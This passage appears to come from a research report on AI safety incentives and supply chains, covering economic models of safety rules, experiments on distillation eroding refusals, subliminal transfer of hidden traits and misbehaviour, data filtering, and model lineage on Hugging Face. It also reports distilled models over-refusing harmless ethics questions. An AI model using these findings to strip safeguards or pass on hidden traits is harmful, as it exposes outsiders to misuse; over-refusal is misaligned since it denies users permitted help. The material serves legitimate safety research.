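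In their model, a generalist trains a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. They first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then raises safety to a level x, and the specialist raises it to a final level y. In the simplest version, revenue equals y, the generalist's work costs x² and the specialist's costs (y − x)². This assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, and that each further improvement costs more than the last.

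With an equal split, the generalist earns y/2 − x² and the specialist earns y/2 − (y − x)². Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to the level it receives, because further improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The generalist stops at 0.25 for the same reason, so the final level is 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can now do no safety work, knowing that the specialist has to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist complies because it still makes a tiny profit. The generalist's half of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but it saves its entire safety budget of 0.0625. Without the rule, the generalist would have lost half its revenue by doing no safety work, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25.

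These are the results for an equal split, calculated from their formulas:

| Minimum safety level | Generalist's level | Final level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
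| 0.50 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the paper's worked example, the two sides agree on how to split the revenue after they learn of the rule. Safety again falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the generalist takes about 88%.

A safety floor lowers safety only under certain conditions. A floor at or above the unregulated level can't do so, because the specialist has to reach it. A very low floor has no effect. With an equal revenue split, the generalist starts to free-ride only when the floor passes 0.375. The effect also disappears if one side takes all the revenue, because a generalist with no revenue does no safety work even without a floor, and a specialist with none would withdraw rather than pay to comply.

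A suitable safety floor for both sides prevents free-riding and can raise both sides' profits (last row of the table). Both would have liked to promise each other more safety work, but neither could trust the other to do it without regulation that made the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

They prove the backfiring result for quadratic costs like those above. They also simulate 49,686 games in which the players invest in both performance and safety, and find the same effect for floors just below the unregulated safety level.

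Tsoy attributes the disagreement between the two models to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and their less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably also matters a lot. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the generalist secures its share of the revenue before it cuts back on safety. In Tsoy's, the firms bargain after the provider has invested, so a less safe model earns a lower fee. Real contracts could set the payment terms before or after the provider invests.

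The two economic models agree more closely about open-weight AI. In both, a developer that gives its weights away and gets no share of downstream revenue has no commercial reason to invest in safety, so there is no investment for a weak downstream rule to discourage.

### Benefits that are hard to see

A firm may fail to adopt a safeguard even when doing so would be profitable. The communication scholar Everett Rogers argues in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002) that practices that protect against future problems spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples of such practices.

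The benefit of preventing a rare incident is hard to see. Suppose the $100,000 of annual harm in the earlier example is a 1% chance each year of a $10 million incident. A firm without the filter has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident. A firm with the filter would probably also have no incident in that time, but would have spent $200,000. Its managers couldn't tell from their own experience whether the filter had prevented anything. Managers might therefore never buy the filter, or might cancel it when money is short, even if their firm would bear the entire loss from an incident.

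Some evidence goes against this account. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, surveyed visitors to a Finnish electricity company's website about renting a solar panel or buying solar electricity. Among 284 respondents, the preventive purpose, in this case limiting climate change, was the factor most strongly associated with wanting to sign up, although the researchers had expected it to put people off. However, the survey measured intentions, and its respondents may be unusually keen on solar power. The offers were also cheap and needed little effort. The result is a good reason not to assume that adoption is always slow, but it is weaker evidence about a company that has to maintain a filter for years.

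Buyers also find safety harder to judge than capability. A customer can try a coding model on real work in an afternoon. Testing whether it resists a determined attacker takes skill, and the failures that matter may be rare. If buyers can't tell which firms have a good safety filter, a firm that has one bears higher costs than rivals without one but can't charge more, even if buyers would gladly pay for the filter.

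Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang term for a bad used car. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were poor and what participants could learn about them. Some participants had no information about the systems, some saw each system's accuracy, and one group also saw the quality of its data, a stand-in for how well it would handle new cases.

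Seeing only the systems' accuracy helped people avoid the poor ones, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. It helped less when most of the systems were poor. People with full information still handed over only about 58% of decisions, although the good systems were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they could have. The experiment supports the idea that partial information can help buyers, but it doesn't show that they will pay for safety. The hidden quality affected the participants' own results, whereas much of the harm from a misused model falls on other people.

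In theory, sellers also have a reason to disclose the quality of their products. If they can prove it cheaply, the best will do so, then the next best, until buyers assume that any seller who stays silent is hiding poor quality. Erlei and colleagues note that this often fails in practice, as sellers advertise favourable benchmark scores and report less about limitations and safety risks. Legal duties to document AI models are one attempt to fix this.

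### Safety features that customers want

Some safety features should spread without help from regulators, as other useful product features do. For example, a bank wants a chatbot that doesn't invent account balances, insult customers or leak their data. The bank bears most of the cost of such failures, sees many of them quickly and can compare suppliers. In the adoption rule, this corresponds to a buyer that bears a large share of the harm and a supplier that gains revenue.

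According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. AI companies therefore share an interest in safety, but a single company may still let others pay to protect the industry's reputation. The report also finds that most risk management is still voluntary, so it depends largely on what companies consider worthwhile.

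The government tests of GLM-5.2 fit this account fairly well. The model did well against hijacking, which would mainly hurt its users, and worse on biology, where the harm would fall on outsiders. But its refusals of openly malicious cyber requests also protect outsiders more than customers, and results from one model are not enough to confirm or reject the account.

Customer demand could protect third parties as a side effect. A company might install a guard model to avoid embarrassment and leave the model's weapons category on because the company has no reason to turn it off. But demand can also weaken safeguards. Security companies want help writing exploits, and a supplier that refuses may lose them to one that doesn't.

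### What each account predicts

| Account | Safety assets most likely to spread | What should change adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | Those that protect the adopter, and those already in the weights | More liability, subsidies or lower costs |
| Tsoy's model | Safety training in paid models with many business customers | More work by the provider, which leads firms to add less |
| Laufer and colleagues' model | Safety work at both levels, if suitable rules cover both | A weak rule for downstream firms alone, which reduces upstream work |
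| Preventive innovations | Those with a quick, visible reward | A recent incident |
| Missing information | Those whose effects buyers can check | Trusted tests or labels, even if costs and liability stay the same |
| Customer demand | Reliability, resistance to hijacking and protection from embarrassment | Requests from paying customers, without any new rule |

Several of these accounts predict that few developers will add a filter against bioweapons requests, so finding few such filters wouldn't show which account is right. It would be more informative to compare how quickly companies adopt a cheap, well-tested tool that protects themselves and an equally cheap tool that protects strangers. If they adopt the first quickly but ignore the second, the main obstacle is probably that the harm falls on others. If they are slow to adopt both, delayed rewards or poor information are more likely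 explanations. A trial that gave some buyers trustworthy test results without changing prices would help separate those two explanations, and developers' own rankings of their obstacles may also help.

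## Experiments on whether safety training survives distillation and fine-tuning

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers may have weak safeguards because it never learned the teacher's refusals, or because the new training damaged refusals it already had. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training their own students, but not by testing released models, because they need to know how the student behaved before training and what the training data contained.

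Researchers usually start with a small open-weight model that already has safety training, so most of their experiments test how much that training is weakened. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as judged by another model. A lower rate means a safer model. To save computing power, most researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

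### Distilling ordinary skills

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used three teacher-student pairs of models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students had 2 to 3 billion. The training data were about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. Half of the training loss measured how well the student predicted the reference answer, and the other half measured how closely it matched the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

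The researchers also varied the chat template, the hidden markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. They trained each student once with these markers and once on plain text. They then tested all the students with the markers, as a normal chat product would use them. These are the attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests:

| Student | Test | Before | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
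|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

None of the training instructions called for a refusal, so neither the teacher's probabilities nor the reference answers rewarded the student for refusing.

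A format shared by teacher and student explains the damage in Budathoki and colleagues' results better than the student's template, which they consider the main cause. When only the student used the chat template, Llama's rate on HarmBench rose by 1.3 points and Gemma's on SORRY-Bench by 2.3. When the teacher used it too, the increases were 27.6 and 35.3 points. Llama also got 17.6 points worse on HarmBench when both models used plain text. Perhaps a student learns more from a teacher that receives the text in the same format, and loses more of its old behaviour in the process.

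The researchers suggest training on plain text and then deploying the model with the chat template. This protects refusals only if people use the template. When the researchers tested on plain text, the Gemma student trained on plain text answered 41% of the SORRY-Bench requests, up from 20% before distillation. The equivalent Qwen student answered 58%, slightly more than the one trained with the template. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can choose the format, so a developer who publishes a student can't rely on this protection.

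The researchers also measured how distillation changed each model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. After distillation with the chat template, Gemma's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original, where 1 would mean no change, and the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along it had halved. After plain-text distillation, the similarity was 0.99. But checking only the refusal direction would have missed the damage to Llama, whose attack success rate on HarmBench more than doubled after plain-text distillation even though its similarity was 0.97.

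### Reasoning models

Refusing harmful requests is only one of the behaviours that can change. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models on six aspects of trustworthiness. The reasoning models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and their developers had produced them by distillation, by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning or by reinforcement learning. The averages for three of the measures were:

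| Measure, with neutral instructions | Ordinary models | Distilled | Fine-tuned on reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score of the text | 17.7% | 20.3% | 41.9% | 31.4% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 32.0% | 82.7% | 15.8% |

In the audit, the safety score on a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers fell from 80% to 20%. This comparison involves distilled models, but the chart's other scores come from models made in other ways, so the chart doesn't show any single model getting worse at everything. Distilled models protected personal data better than ordinary ones. When the prompt included examples that encouraged leaks, distilled models leaked in 50% of cases, compared with 97% for ordinary models.

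A distilled model may refuse a third of harmless ethics questions and still answer more of the dangerous requests, so counting refusals alone would make it look cautious.

Kini and colleagues link these changes to how far a model has drifted from its ordinary counterpart. They measure drift by comparing the probabilities the two models give to the same answers. Drift is a poor guide to whether a change is good or bad. On the toxicity prompts, a small distilled model had drifted about as far as one made by reinforcement learning, but on average distillation raised toxicity by 2.6 points and reinforcement learning by 13.7. The audit relies on models that other people trained, with different data and methods, so it can't isolate the effect of distillation as well as Budathoki and colleagues could.

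### Learning the answer without the restraint

A student model can learn its teacher's conclusions without learning to explain them as carefully. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge when a question about demographic groups calls for treating the groups differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may have good reason to prefer a Catholic as director of religious education, but a company has no such reason to consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. The main student, Llama 3 8B, learned from 4,800 examples in which DeepSeek-Chat explained the correct answer. Its accuracy on 1,624 test questions rose from 39% to 68%.

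The distilled model's explanation was more harmful than the original model's in 435 of the test cases, or 27%. On the diocese question, the original model gave the wrong answer but a harmless reason, that hiring should depend on qualifications. The distilled model gave the right answer but added that Catholics "possess superior moral understanding". About two-thirds of the 435 cases were severe, typically because the distilled model did not point out a harmful assumption that the original model had noticed.

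The same categories of harm appeared in only 2% of the teacher's explanations, so the student can't have copied most of its harmful content from them. The teacher had instructions to avoid repeating hateful or toxic content, which it followed partly by leaving things out. The student received only the finished explanations, which don't show what the teacher omitted.

Pan and colleagues then had the teacher write safer explanations for the 435 cases and trained the student on those as well, which reduced the number of cases to 119. This probably overstates the benefit, because the 435 cases came from the test set and the student was trained on corrected answers to the same questions. But on 280 separate real-world questions, the retrained student handled harmful premises properly 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the original.

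They also tried asking the teacher for more cautious explanations from the start. That cut the number of harmful cases to 182 before any repair, but accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment fell from 72% to 60%.

### Distilling safety itself

If ordinary training data contain too few refusals, a developer could deliberately collect them from a teacher model. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts from a safety dataset in ten languages. It then tested the fine-tuned models on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages missing from the training data. Attacks on o1-mini succeeded 3.1% of the time on the same test.

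| Student | Before | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became more vulnerable after training on the full set of responses, although Llama's increase was small enough to be due to chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar result, 19.8%. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

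Zhang and colleagues think that how o1-mini refuses is part of the problem. Another model classified 57% of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which carefully discuss a sensitive subject without giving dangerous information. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, and cut Gemma's loss of safety by more than half. The dataset's smaller size may also have helped, and the researchers report no comparison with a random subset of the same size. Scores on a mathematics test fell by 4 to 9 points with either the full or the smaller dataset.

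A boundary response, which answers a dangerous question only up to a point, is hard for a student model to imitate because its training data includes the teacher's answer but not the reasoning that determined where to stop. From such examples, a small student may learn to give long, helpful-sounding answers to dangerous questions.

Deliberative alignment is meant to pass on the reasoning as well. The teacher receives a written safety policy with each prompt, writes out how the policy applies, and then answers. The developer removes the policy and trains the student on the reasoning and the answer, so that the student learns to apply the policy without being given it.

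Pathmanathan and Huang tried this with seven teacher models and six student models in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. A weak teacher could also make a student less capable. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model taught Qwen 2.5 14B, the student's general ability fell by about half.

The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that, for many prompts a student had failed, more than half of its answers were safe. The unsafe answers tended to be closer to what the student's original model would have written, so some of the student's old behaviour had apparently survived the training. The researchers therefore generated eight answers and chose the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's.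 This cut attack success rates by about 28% to 35% on average across three tests. It also lowered scores by about 8% on mathematics and about 11% on general knowledge, and a company would have to pay to generate eight answers for each one it delivered.

### When safety distillation works

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, had more success by making the teacher out of the student itself. They

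1. found the pattern of internal activity that accompanies the model's refusals,
2. strengthened it in a copy of the model, which then refused everything, harmless requests included,
3. picked the 50 tokens that this copy favoured most compared with the original, and
4. let the student answer 100 harmful prompts in its own words, adjusting its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the copy's.

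Averaged over seven safety tests, the attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3 4B. It fell much less for the Llama models, from 5.3% to 4.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.8% to 3.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. General ability changed by less than one point in all four models. The method also needs a few hundred example instructions to find the refusal pattern and the tokens, which is still very little data.

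SafeSteer's students had an easier task than Zhang and colleagues' students, which had to reproduce thousands of long answers in the style of another model, o1-mini. SafeSteer's students could already refuse, and training only had to make them do so more often. They were trained on their own wording, and the loss excluded almost every token that wasn't typical of a refusal, so training had little opportunity to damage anything else.

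Training on data labelled as safe can still make a model more vulnerable to attack. In Li and colleagues' comparison, one of the rival methods, which trained on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences, raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B from 3.8% to 15.8%.

Safety distillation therefore seems to work best when the behavior being taught is simple and close to what the student can already do. The evidence for this is limited, because the experiments differ in many ways and only the simple-refusal test changed a single factor. SafeSteer also doesn't transfer safety from one developer's model to another's. It could help a downstream developer restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened, but a model that never learned to refuse may have no refusal pattern to strengthen.

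### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that students can also learn traits that no reader would notice in their training examples. For example, they gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to favour owls. They call this subliminal learning, and found that broad misbehaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

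When they first announced the result in 2025, in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues wrote that it occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theory behind this condition, and a simplified calculation shows how it works. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. Training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small step size. To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

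Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student against the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If that change gave the teacher a preference for owls, the student may pick up some of the preference by moving the same way. The argument fails when the student starts from different weights, because the same change Δ need not have the same effect on them.

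An owl preference is harmless, but weakened refusals can pass through harmless data too. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teachers to varying degrees and collected their answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on each set of answers, plus a control student on answers from the unmodified teacher. They then calculated how much of the teacher's deterioration had passed to the student:

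transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's attack success rate rose from 4% to 92%. Its student reached 60%, compared with 6% for the control. The ratio of the student's 54-point difference from the control to the teacher's 88-point rise was 0.61. Llama's highest ratio was 0.32, though 19% of the teacher's outputs at that setting were garbled. When milder damage led the Llama teacher to answer 45% of harmful requests, its students answered only 5%.

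An attentive reader might have noticed part of the signal in this experiment, because a teacher that no longer refuses might also include fewer warnings in its answers to harmless questions. Number sequences are therefore a stricter test.

### How strict is the shared-base condition?

Later experiments show that the shared-base condition usually holds but has exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the original claim, finding that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues, working with much smaller models, did find transfer between different ones. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, and the typical gain among those runs was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% of runs did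 so, and the typical gain was 2.5 points.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger models. A Qwen teacher with a preference for cats wrote one million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers and a Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Each result comes from a single training run, although smaller repeat runs showed the same gap.

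The same work cites research in which hidden traits crossed between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Commercial distillation mostly uses ordinary language, so experiments with numbers may underestimate how easily traits cross in commercial settings.

Transfer varies, and nobody fully understands why. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that hidden preferences also passed through eight other kinds of fine-tuning task, but unevenly. Fine-tuning on summaries transferred a preference for whales almost perfectly and one for giraffes not at all. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues describe the traits they tested as simplistic.

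In the supply chain, the risk is probably greatest among derivatives of the same open model. A developer who trains a copy of Qwen on answers from another company's modified Qwen meets the shared-base condition, and could inherit a fault that inspecting the data would not reveal. A Chinese laboratory that trains its own base model on Claude's answers does not meet this condition, so its model is likely to inherit little of Claude's hidden traits, good or bad.

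### Fine-tuning without a teacher

Distillation is a form of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when there is no teacher model. According to Kini and colleagues, Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen when the developer has no harmful intent. Newer experiments help show how much of the damage comes from the teacher.

For comparison, Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the same students on the same harmless instructions without a teacher, using only the reference answers. With the chat template, Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 16% to 53%, about the same as with a teacher. Across the three students and two tests, the rates with and without a teacher were within about two points of each other in four of six cases. In the other two, both on HarmBench, the rate was higher with a teacher. Llama's was 39.8% with a teacher and 22.5% without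 one, and Gemma's was 19.6% with a teacher and 13.3% without one.

This is a small version of the controlled comparison that the government tests of Chinese models lack. It suggests that training on harmless answers from any source would also cause much of the damage blamed on distillation, though a teacher model can make it worse.

In Kini and colleagues' audit, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning did more damage than distillation on most measures. Some of these models may simply have been broken, since they answered almost no factual questions correctly and refused about three-quarters of them, including questions about events before their training ended. The two training methods can also overlap, because the written-out reasoning can itself come from another model.

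Reinforcement learning had its own side effects, including the largest rise in stereotyped answers. A reward for correct answers gives no guidance on how the model should treat people. Companies that adapt open models for coding, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, often train with such rewards, so they have reason to check behaviour that the rewards don't measure.

People also remove safety training on purpose. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

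### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but it can't supply facts that the developer filtered out of the pretraining data, the text a model learns from first.

Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by O'Brien, who is also one of Casper's co-authors, and others. Filtering the training data greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological risks, and it used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole scientific or engineering fields can build more durable safeguards into open models, which then resist attempts to teach them the missing material from a few examples. Enough further training on enough data can still undo any safeguard.

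Filtering works less well for other kinds of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, it doesn't durably prevent toxic language or make a model refuse harmful requests, and it has failed on some narrow scientific topics. Nobody yet knows how well it could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filter also discarded many harmless documents, which could make a model less useful to biologists.

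A filtered model can still use dangerous material that a user or a search tool gives it. A downstream developer could also restore the filtered-out knowledge by distilling answers from a teacher trained on unfiltered data. This would probably require prompts about that subject, so a dataset of coding problems is unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

The main contrary result is that OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective, according to 2025 work by Wallace and others that Casper and colleagues cite. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filter may matter, but developers often don't document how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filtering.

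The gpt-oss result means a safeguard can reach every downstream developer and survive their fine-tuning but still do little to reduce harm. Filtering remains the most promising of these methods for protecting open models against accidental damage, but only where a developer can show that the released model lacks the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove.

### From small models to commercial training

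Nearly all the students in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, while Kimi K2.5 has more than a trillion. It isn't clear whether larger models would lose more of their safety training or less. Zhang and colleagues' larger students also deteriorated, but the amount depended more on model family than on size.

Most of the experiments also end as soon as the distillation or fine-tuning does, whereas a commercial developer can add safety training after teaching the model to code and reason. The experiments show how much safety behavior the developer may need to restore, but they can't predict the attack success rate of the finished product. This later training may be why Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests despite the distillation that American agencies allege.

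SafeSteer suggests that restoring simple refusals needn't be difficult, at least in small models. If the same is true of large models, a commercial model that complies with obviously harmful requests probably does so more because of its developer's priorities than because of any technical obstacle. Requests that don't state their purpose, like the exploit-building tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused, are a harder problem. The experiments in this section mostly use single harmful questions, so they provide little evidence about how to teach a model restraint with such requests or how easily it would lose that restraint.

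The results vary so much between models that a downstream developer can't estimate the damage from someone else's experiment. Training on the same 15,000 instructions raised Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench by 35 points and Llama's by 4. An upstream developer tests the model before anyone changes it, so a company that fine-tunes the model has to run the tests again. For distilled commercial models, the most useful evidence would be safety test results from before distillation, right after it, and after the final safety training.

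## What model repositories show about inheritance and uptake

Experiments can measure how much fine-tuning damages a model's refusals, but not how often developers modify models in practice or which documents they pass on. Public repositories hold some of that information. On Hugging Face, each model has a page with its files, its tags and usually a model card.

### Rebuilding a family tree

Developers who upload a derivative model to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its parent and how they changed it. The tags cover fine-tuning, merging several models, adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights) and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to link 1.86 million models into family trees.

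One of the trees starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen come directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own, so the remaining 128 models descend from those two. If the developer of either one accidentally weakened its refusals, every model descended from it started from the weakened version. The tree can't show whether this happened, because the tags don't record what a model refused before and after fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also report that people have deliberately tuned thousands of derivatives to disable safeguards.

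Laufer and colleagues also measured how closely related models resemble each other. They compared the terms in each model's tags and other metadata, giving rare terms more weight. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, but two siblings fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would have taken the siblings in different directions, leaving each closer to the parent than to the other, so developers must tend to make the same kinds of change. However, the study compared only descriptions of the models, and two models with identical tags may refuse very different requests.

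The trees also have gaps. They depend on developers filling in the tags, and they often treat different sizes of the same model as separate families. Modified models that companies keep private, such as Cursor's Composer 2, don't appear. Distillation has no separate tag, so developers can publish a student model without naming its teacher.

### Licences and use policies

Some licences contain safety rules. Google's Gemma licence prohibits uses such as generating pornography, and anyone who passes on a Gemma model or a derivative has to include the licence.

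Laufer and colleagues found that the licence tag changed in 15% of about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models, mostly from restrictive licences to looser ones. They ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran down the list. In that ranking, 84% of changes ran down the list, compared with about half if changes were random. When a Gemma derivative had a different licence, it was usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions.

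They suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action. Carelessness probably explains some of the pattern, since a developer may drop Google's licence just by choosing the wrong option on a form, while hardly anyone would add it to a derivative of another company's model. 85% of derivatives kept their parent's licence tag. Where the tag changed, the next developer sees no use restrictions, even if Google's terms still apply.

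Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) give inconsistent results in *Economies of Open Intelligence* on licences with acceptable-use policies. They write in a chart caption that these licences are replacing open ones, but their table shows the licences' share of downloads falling from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025. The table shows a clearer trend towards models with no documented licence, which rose from 17% of downloads up to 2022 to 31% in 2025. Gated models, whose developers make users accept conditions or share contact details before downloading, made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025.

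### Shorter model cards

Model cards get shorter as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". These phrases appeared only on fine-tuned models and adapters, so they probably come from training software that writes a card at the end of a run.

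A short card can still be adequate. It may link to the parent's card, and software may record the training settings more reliably than a busy developer would. Length is also a poor guide to the quality of a card's safety content, so someone has to read the card to judge it.

Disclosure of training data has fallen too. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with named, public training data accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022 and 40% in 2025. But they judged each derivative only on the data its own developer had added, so a derivative of a fully documented model counted as undisclosed if its developer said nothing about new data. Growth in derivatives may therefore explain part of the fall.

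Even when the information exists, users may look for it in the wrong place. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. The two groups differed significantly on where to record 16 of 20 kinds of information. For example, 68% of publishers put training settings in the README file, while 42% of users expected them in a configuration file. For test results, 65% of publishers used the README, while 38% of users looked in the model card. This second mismatch may be mostly about names, since on Hugging Face the README file is the model card.

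In the survey, 22% of publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. Publishers most often blamed gaps in documentation on lack of time. Fewer than a third of publishers or users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The true shares may be lower, because only 5% to 7% of the people invited took part, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most. Hidden upstream models were among the top three worries of 6% of users.

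Ajibode and colleagues also asked what people would do if a parent model turned out to be biased or insecure. Both groups said they would rely more on testing their own model or application than on examining its ancestry. Testing is reasonable for faults they know how to test for, but it would probably miss the kind of hidden trait that can pass from a teacher model to a student model through number sequences.

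### Downloads and repackaged models

Family trees don't show how many people use each model. Longpre and colleagues add download counts from Hugging Face's internal records for June 2020 to August 2025. In a hand-checked sample covering about half of all downloads, only 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of modification. Long chains like Granite's exist, but most use seems to be of original models or models modified only once.

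However, repackagers have become important. They convert other developers' models into forms that are easier to run, often by quantizing them. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. People who download from a repackager's page may not see the original model card or its warnings unless the repackager copied or linked to them.

These figures are better than the public counters because Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Some old models still had implausibly high counts. For instance, the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, had automated tests that kept downloading OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone was using. The researchers therefore based their main rankings on downloads within a year of a model's creation.

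That correction makes sense for ranking new models, but less for tracking safety tools. Automated tests would still inflate a new guard model's count, while a company's download of an older guard to protect a new product would not count at all. Like the public counters, the records can't show how much a company uses its copy or whether it has switched the guard on.

### Warnings about flagged models

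Public code gives somewhat better evidence of use, and researchers have relied on it to track models with known security problems. Many of these problems involve pickle, a Python file format that can hold program instructions as well as weights. Opening a pickle file can run any code hidden in it, such as a command to delete the user's files.

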